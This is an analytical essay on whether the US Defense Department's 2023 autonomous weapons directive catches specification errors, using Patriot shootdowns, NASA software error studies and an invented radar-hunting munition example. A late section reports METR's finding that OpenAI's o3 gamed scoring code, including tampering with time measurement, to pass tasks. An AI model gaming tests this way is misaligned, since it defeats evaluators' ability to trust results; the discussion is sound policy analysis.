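### The limits of accident investigations

Five cases over 36 years are enough to show that an error is possible but not to estimate its frequency, partly because nobody has published a count of the near misses. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot crews came close to shooting friendly aircraft in 1991, but incidents without a loss rarely lead to a board of inquiry.

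All five also involve defensive systems whose crews had little time. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defense, examines the Vincennes and Patriot along with the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, but these added cases also involve air defense weapons. An offensive munition that searches for radars might make other mistakes, which could be harder to discover. The British knew at once that they had lost a Tornado, but a military whose munition destroyed the wrong radar deep in enemy territory might count the strike as a success.

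Four of the five cases happened before the directive existed, and the fifth involved a combat system decades older than the directive. The cases are evidence about how weapons go wrong, but they aren't enough to determine whether the directive makes such accidents less likely.

The investigators didn't use the categories in the table either. They mostly wanted to know what happened, whether people had followed the rules, and who was responsible. Such an inquiry can easily miss a specification error, because no part is broken and people may have obeyed every order. An investigator could then blame the operator, who was the last person able to prevent the shot. The British board may have looked harder at Patriot's criteria because British airmen had died and the weapon belonged to another country. The board also had generous help from the US Army, and said it could not have formed such an accurate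 picture without it.

Secrecy and missing data also limit the diagnosis. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary says there is often too little data to pin down the exact causes. The Ministry of Defence published its conclusion about the missile criteria but not the speeds, heights and angles they contained, so outsiders can't work out how much tighter the criteria needed to be to exclude the Tornado.

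## Whether the directive catches specification errors

Like accident investigators, the people who design, test and approve a weapon can overlook a specification error because nothing is broken. The 2023 text gives them more chances to notice one than the 2012 text did, but most of those chances depend on somebody thinking to ask whether a targeting rule is right. Only one clause requires officials to ask, and it covers only the weapons that go through senior review.

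### How often software errors begin in the requirements

Spacecraft provide better data on specification errors than weapons do, because their engineers keep detailed records of what went wrong. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied the software errors that engineers found while testing two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She counted 87 safety-related errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, and traced each one to the human mistake behind it and then to the project weakness that made the mistake more likely.

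About half of these errors involved software that performed a function incorrectly, mainly because people had misunderstood or failed to recognize what the software needed to do. In nearly half of the errors with that cause, a requirement was missing altogether. Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to come from inadequate requirements, while other errors more often come from the design.

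Not all of these would be specification errors in the sense used here. A programmer who misreads a correct requirement produces a software fault, because the code departs from the specification. A missing requirement is a specification error, because code that follows the specification perfectly will still do the wrong thing.

Lutz also found that wrong values for a condition or limit were especially dangerous, and that 73% of these faults were safety-related. In 2003, Patriot's criteria for recognizing a missile were limits of this kind and were too broad.

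A later NASA study supports the same conclusion. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop classified 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, most involving spacecraft, rockets or aircraft. In 40% of them, engineers could have avoided the problem by adding code for a situation that nobody had anticipated or written a requirement for. Only 16% were traditional programming errors, among which Prokop includes the Patriot clock error at Dhahran. In 85% of the incidents, the software produced a wrong output instead of stopping, so a weapon with a bad rule might well appear to be working normally.

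Prokop's team judged with hindsight whether extra code would have helped, and the famous accidents it studied aren't a random sample. In her view, more detailed requirements could have prevented many of these errors, but engineers write far less detailed ones in practice. Her example is the F-22 fighter's first deployment in 2007, when its software couldn't cope with crossing the international date line. She asks whether the requirements should have covered the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

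The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is probably the closest parallel to the friendly ship. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, describes the most likely explanation:

1. Sensors on the lander's legs were meant to detect the ground, so that the software could shut down the engines on landing.
2. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements didn't mention it.
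3. The software therefore treated the false signal as a landing.
4. At a height of 40 meters it shut down the engines, and the lander hit the surface at 22 meters per second.

Somebody knew the important fact, but nobody wrote it into the rule. The same thing happens if intelligence staff know that a friendly navy uses a certain radar but the munition's targeting rule doesn't account for it.

These studies can't provide an error rate for weapons, because a Mars lander doesn't face enemies who try to deceive it and doesn't have to distinguish friends from enemies. These differences give weapon designers more situations to anticipate, so I expect missing requirements to be at least as much of a problem for them.

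### Whether a bad targeting rule counts as an error

The directive's definition of an unintended engagement is the best evidence that it covers specification errors, because the definition depends on what commanders and operators intended, not on the weapon's design. The attack on the friendly ship therefore counts as unintended, even though the munition followed its specification.

This works only if "intended" refers to the commander's purpose in launching the munition. It is much more natural to say that he intended to attack enemy radars and used the library to find them than that he intended to attack any radar in the area that matched the library. On the second description, he intended to attack the friendly ship, and no matching rule could ever be wrong. Commanders could remove any doubt by stating in their orders what the attack is for, as well as which settings to use.

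In 2023, a Pentagon official came close to the less sensible reading when responding to an objection from Human Rights Watch. The old definition of an unintended engagement covered force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets, while the new one covers force used "against" them. Human Rights Watch worried that the Department would no longer try to prevent indirect harm, such as harm to civilians from damaged infrastructure. The official replied that the Department meant to broaden the definition to cover "anything that is targeted, that wasn't designed to be targeted".

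Taken literally, that reply would exclude the friendly ship, because the munition was designed to target the ship's model of radar. The remark shouldn't carry much weight, because the official was speaking informally at a briefing and the directive's own word is "intend". But it shows how easily someone can confuse what commanders want with what designers specified.

The definition of failure is less helpful, because a weapon that performs as designed may not count as failing. The duty to design weapons to minimize failures might therefore not cover an error in the weapon's targeting rule. Many engineers would find this reading natural. Leveson, for example, writes that in most of the accidents she studied the components met their specifications, "i.e., they did not fail".

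The best reply is that the Department of Defense defines failure more broadly than Leveson does and includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among its causes. The 2023 text also defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements, so it would make little sense to exclude specification errors, which are one of the main ways those engagements happen. I think the broader reading is right, although a program manager under pressure could defend the narrower one.

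A program that accepts the broader reading could still look for errors with the wrong methods. Two common methods of safety analysis look for possible failures. Failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences, and fault tree analysis works backward from an accident to the failures that could cause it. Leveson argues that engineers developed both for hardware that wears out, and that neither is very effective against design errors.

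She gives the example of Ariane 5, a European rocket that exploded on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from the earlier Ariane 4. The engineers had installed a backup computer in case of random hardware failures, but both computers received the same unexpected value and shut down, as designed. Similarly, an engineer could fit the radar-hunting munition with two receivers and a spare processor, and it would still attack the friendly ship because all of them would produce the same result.

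### What testing can find

The second good reason to think the directive catches specification errors is that it requires validation and realistic testing for every weapon it covers. Unlike verification, validation can find these errors because it compares the weapon with its users' needs.

The rule for AI is weaker because it uses the word "validate" but measures robustness against design requirements, which is verification. An AI system that reproduces a mistake in those requirements can therefore pass.

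However, this rule adds to the general testing requirements. A weapon that uses AI must still go through realistic testing as a whole, which could reveal that a robust AI given a bad rule attacks something it shouldn't. The Department's ethical principles also call for AI with the ability "to detect and avoid unintended consequences". That is as close as the directive comes to requiring a weapon that can catch mistakes in its own instructions. The principle wouldn't apply to the example weapon, which uses no AI.

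The directive also requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. This should make requirements less vague, but a concrete, testable requirement can still be wrong. For example, a weapon could meet the requirement "Attack any radar whose pulses match a library entry to within 1%" and still attack a radar it shouldn't.

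Some evidence suggests that testing finds missing requirements. *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, by Lutz and Mikulski, examines 326 reports of problems found while testing the software for NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers. In 65 of them, people discovered something new about the requirements. The engineers responded to 38 of these by adding a requirement, usually by changing the software. In the other 27, the software was right and the testers had misunderstood what it was supposed to do.

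Testing didn't find everything, though. The same study covered 189 of the most critical problems that occurred after launch on seven other spacecraft. Of these, 25 involved a discovery about requirements, and 18 of the 25 led to a new requirement. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they include only critical problems, but they show that experienced teams were still discovering what their software should do after launch.

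The rover testers found these problems partly because they reported any behavior that surprised them, including behavior that met the requirements. Testers who only marked each trial as a pass or a fail would have missed some of the problems. The directive doesn't require such reports, but it does require "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", and recording every surprise would be an easy way to begin that analysis.

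Lutz and Mikulski recommend taking even false alarms seriously, because correct behavior that confuses a tester may later confuse the system's operators. The officer who ordered Patriot's launchers to "ready" in 2003 misunderstood the system in this way and didn't expect one to fire. If the same behavior had surprised a tester first, the Army might have changed the controls or the training.

### The clause on engagement logic

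Paragraph 4.1.c(3), which the Department added in 2023, is the strongest reason to think that the directive catches specification errors. Before formal development, the senior officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". The design includes the weapon's engagement logic, so the officials have to ask whether the rule it follows is right, even if they expect the weapon to follow it perfectly.

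One problem is that supervised defensive weapons are exempt from this check, although they have caused some of the best-known accidents. The usual reply is that operators watch these weapons and can stop them, that the weapons may select only equipment as targets, and that they still have to pass the directive's ordinary tests.

These protections help against some errors but are weak against a bad rule. Operators can stop an attack only if they can tell it is a mistake. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and very little information apart from the computer's classification. An aircraft also counts as equipment, so the limit on targets wouldn't have protected the two men inside it.

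Requiring three senior officials to review every defensive gun could delay weapons that protect people, which is a good argument against it. The Department could instead require each program to answer the same question about engagement logic in writing, and have someone outside the program read the answer. That would take much less time than a senior review.

The officials also have difficulty verifying that the weapon fits the commander's intent, because they review it years before that intent exists. They can't know which war the weapon will be used in, who the allies will be, or which radars a commander will want to spare.

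Much of what commanders want is predictable. No commander wants to hit a friendly ship or a civilian airport, and reviewers can check for those risks at any time. Other wishes are harder to predict. For example, a commander might want to spare an enemy radar because it also guides airliners, or because the commander's own side is gathering intelligence from its signals.

Reviewers can check that the commander will be able to express these wishes, for example by deleting a library entry or marking a no-attack zone on the map, without having to guess them in advance. The clause supports this check because it covers how forces plan to use the weapon as well as how engineers design it. By this test, a munition with a fixed library would be poorly designed even if every entry was correct on the day of the review.

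### Correcting a rule after fielding

Before a weapon is fielded, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct "any unintended system behaviors" found later. This wording covers a bad targeting rule that the software carries out correctly, because the behavior doesn't have to come from a fault in the code. It also implies that the drafters expected some errors to survive testing.

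But engineers can correct only the errors that somebody has noticed. To find them, the directive relies on monitoring for changes. This would help with a rule that was right at first and became wrong later, as when an ally buys a radar that is already in the library. It would help less with a rule that was wrong from the start, because nothing would have changed.

Even so, monitoring could catch some mistakes in the original specification. Sending a weapon to a new region changes its operating environment, and a careful military service would then review the weapon's targeting rules. The monitors would also need reports on what the weapon actually attacked, which are hard to get from a munition that destroys itself.

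People can sometimes correct a bad rule without changing the software. Spacecraft teams found a missing requirement after launch in 18 cases, and in seven of them the team added the requirement to its operating procedures. Lutz and Mikulski point out that this avoids the risk of altering complicated software but depends on people remembering the procedure every time. They consider this approach riskier for a long mission, because the staff will change.

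A commander who learned about the friendly ships could likewise order his units not to launch the munition near them. That might take an hour, while a tested software update might take weeks. But other units might not hear about the order, and a weapon can stay in service for decades. A sensible response would be to give the order immediately and then change the software.

### A munition that meets 40 matching radars

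Suppose the Army launches many of the example munitions during a campaign, and they encounter 40 radars that match the library. Of these, 36 belong to the enemy, two are on friendly ships, one is at a civilian airport, and one belongs to a neutral country. The munition recognizes a matching radar 99% of the time and attacks every radar it recognizes.

The expected numbers are:

- all attacks: 40 × 0.99 = 39.6
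- unintended attacks: 4 × 0.99 = 3.96

About 10% of the attacks are therefore unintended, but a tester who scores the munition against its specification will count every attack on a matching radar as a success and report a 99% success rate.

The test score measures *r*, the chance that the munition recognizes a matching radar. If *k* of the *N* matching radars aren't hostile, the share of attacks that are unintended is *rk*/*rN*, or *k*/*N*. This share doesn't depend on *r*, so the test score can't be used to estimate it.

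The Army might try to improve the munition by buying a better receiver that recognizes 99.9% of matching radars, or by keeping the old receiver and adding a list of places the munition must not attack. Suppose the list protects three of the four non-hostile radars but also wrongly protects two enemy radars near places on the list.

| Version | Expected attacks | Unintended attacks | Share unintended | Score against the original specification | Score against the commander's intent |
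|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.6 | 4.0 | 10% | 99% | 89% |
| Better receiver | 40.0 | 4.0 | 10% | 99.9% | 90% |
| Original receiver with protected places | 34.7 | 1.0 | 3% | 87% | 92% |

The last column counts an enemy radar attacked or a non-hostile radar spared as a success. By that measure, the protected places help more than the better receiver. But a tester who still used the original specification would think the protected places had made the munition much worse, because it now ignores five radars that it was supposed to attack under that specification.

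The better receiver slightly increases the expected number of unintended attacks, from 3.96 to 3.996, because the munition follows the bad rule more reliably. This illustrates why work on hardware and software faults can't substitute for work on the rule.

These numbers are invented, and the real share could be almost zero over an empty desert or much higher in a busy strait. The example also ignores attacks on radars that don't match the library at all. Still, an inexpensive test could reveal an error this common. Twenty-nine trials with the same mix of radars as the campaign would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one unintended attack. The testers would then only have to count it as a mistake.

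### Which provisions catch which errors

The table compares what the main provisions could do about each kind of error. The last column covers whether those provisions could have caught the broad missile criteria behind the Tornado shootdown if the 2023 text had applied to Patriot at the time.

| Provision | Hardware fault | Software fault | Specification error | Patriot's missile criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
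| Verification | Yes | Yes | No | No, the computer worked as programmed |
| Validation and realistic testing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if tests include non-targets and testers score against users' intentions | Yes, with friendly aircraft descending toward the battery |
| Testing AI against design requirements | Sometimes | Yes | Not if the requirements contain the mistake | No |
| Limits on time and area | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Limit the harm | Little help, since friendly aircraft were flying nearby |
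| Senior check of engagement logic | Not directly | Not directly | Yes, for weapons that need review | No, Patriot would probably be exempt |
| Monitoring for changes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if a change exposes the mistake | Yes, if the Army had treated the war in Iraq as a new environment |
| Rapid reprogramming | Rarely | Yes, once somebody notices | Yes, once somebody notices | Only after an accident or near miss |
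| Legal review | Rarely | Rarely | Only if the rule raises a legal problem | Unlikely |

Validation is the provision most likely to have caught the Patriot error. Testers could have flown a friendly aircraft on a normal landing approach toward a battery, with the aircraft's identification equipment switched off, and checked how the computer classified it. This wouldn't have required unusual foresight, since identification equipment was known to be unreliable and landing approaches are routine.

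Monitoring could also have helped if the Army had compared the criteria with the known threat from Iraq when it sent Patriot there. The 2012 text had no comparable duty to monitor for changes, so the 2023 revision is an improvement in this respect.

Finding the error might not have been enough, however, since the Army hadn't acted on similar warnings from tests before the war. The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence", which should lead a service to correct a serious mistake. But if the weapon is exempt, none of the three senior officials has to be satisfied that the service has corrected it.

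The clause that most directly addresses specification errors would probably not have applied to the accident that best illustrates them. This is a strong reason to extend the check on engagement logic to exempt weapons, whether or not they go through the full senior review.

### AI systems that meet the letter of a goal

A person writes the munition's targeting rule, and another person can read it. Machine learning can make specification errors harder to find, because developers may specify a goal or a score and leave the system to learn how to achieve it. If the score is slightly wrong, the system can learn to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Researchers call this **specification gaming** or reward hacking.

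In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. The model could see the scoring code in the first set. When asked to write a faster program in one task, it found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and interfered with how that software measured time.

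The percentages shouldn't be applied to weapons, because they come from computer tasks and o3 is no longer a recent model. The large difference between the two sets also suggests that the rate depends heavily on the task. But the result does show that a capable system can pass a test while defeating the test's purpose, which is a problem for any directive that relies on tests.

In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, described a simulated drone that killed its operator for preventing it from destroying targets. He later said this was a hypothetical thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, so the story is not evidence of specification errors in weapons.

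The directive provides some protection against specification gaming. It requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain, which should help reviewers find out what a system has learned, if the technology allows it. The Department's testing manual also requires that test data be kept from the developers, making it harder for a model to do well by memorizing the answers. Neither measure helps if the testers share the developers' mistaken idea of success. A recognition model trained and tested on the 40 radars could score 99% without gaming the specification, because attacking the four wrong ones would be part of its goal.

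### Mistaken and unlawful orders

A weapon can also do exactly what its commander wants when the commander is wrong about the target. Suppose he orders his forces to destroy a particular radar because a report places an enemy unit there. The report is out of date, and the radar belongs to a civilian weather station. The munition destroys it. The hardware and software work correctly, and the targeting rule matches the order.

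This isn't a specification error, and it probably isn't an unintended engagement either, because the commander chose that radar as the target. The same could be said of the Vincennes, whose captain meant to hit the aircraft his missiles hit but had misidentified it.

The definition would cover honest mistakes if destroying the weather station counted as unintended because the commander meant to attack only an enemy radar. But a weapon's record would then depend on the quality of the intelligence behind each order, which its designers can't control. The definition would also still exclude attacks that a commander orders knowing the target is civilian.

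The directive has no general way to measure error in such a case, because it measures error against what commanders and operators intend. Better testing and a better targeting rule would only make the munition more likely to carry out the order. The definition of an unintended engagement mentions the law of war only in setting the limit on collateral damage, so an attack isn't unintended simply because it is illegal.

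Only the directive's law-of-war duties and legal reviews bear directly on an order that is itself wrong. Paragraph 1.2.b requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. This could include checking whether the report about the weather station was still current. Paragraph 2.12 repeats the duty for combatant commanders. An order to attack a target known to be civilian would violate both paragraphs.

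The legal reviews happen much earlier, when the Department of Defense plans to buy, develop or modify a weapon. Lawyers can object if the weapon's intended use would be unlawful. They don't review each order under this procedure, so the reviews wouldn't stop a commander from misusing a lawful weapon. The department wrote in 2012 that these reviews "should ensure consistency" with the law, and changed this in 2023 to "must address consistency". The new wording makes it clearer that lawyers have to consider the question, but "address" is a weaker verb than "ensure".

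The remaining people who could catch the error are those who receive the order. US service members have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and the directive doesn't change this. But autonomy can make it harder for them to recognize one. A pilot sent to bomb a building might see ambulances outside and turn back. The operators who launch the munition may see only a patrol area, a time limit and a list of radar models, and they couldn't tell from these that the radar belonged to a weather station.
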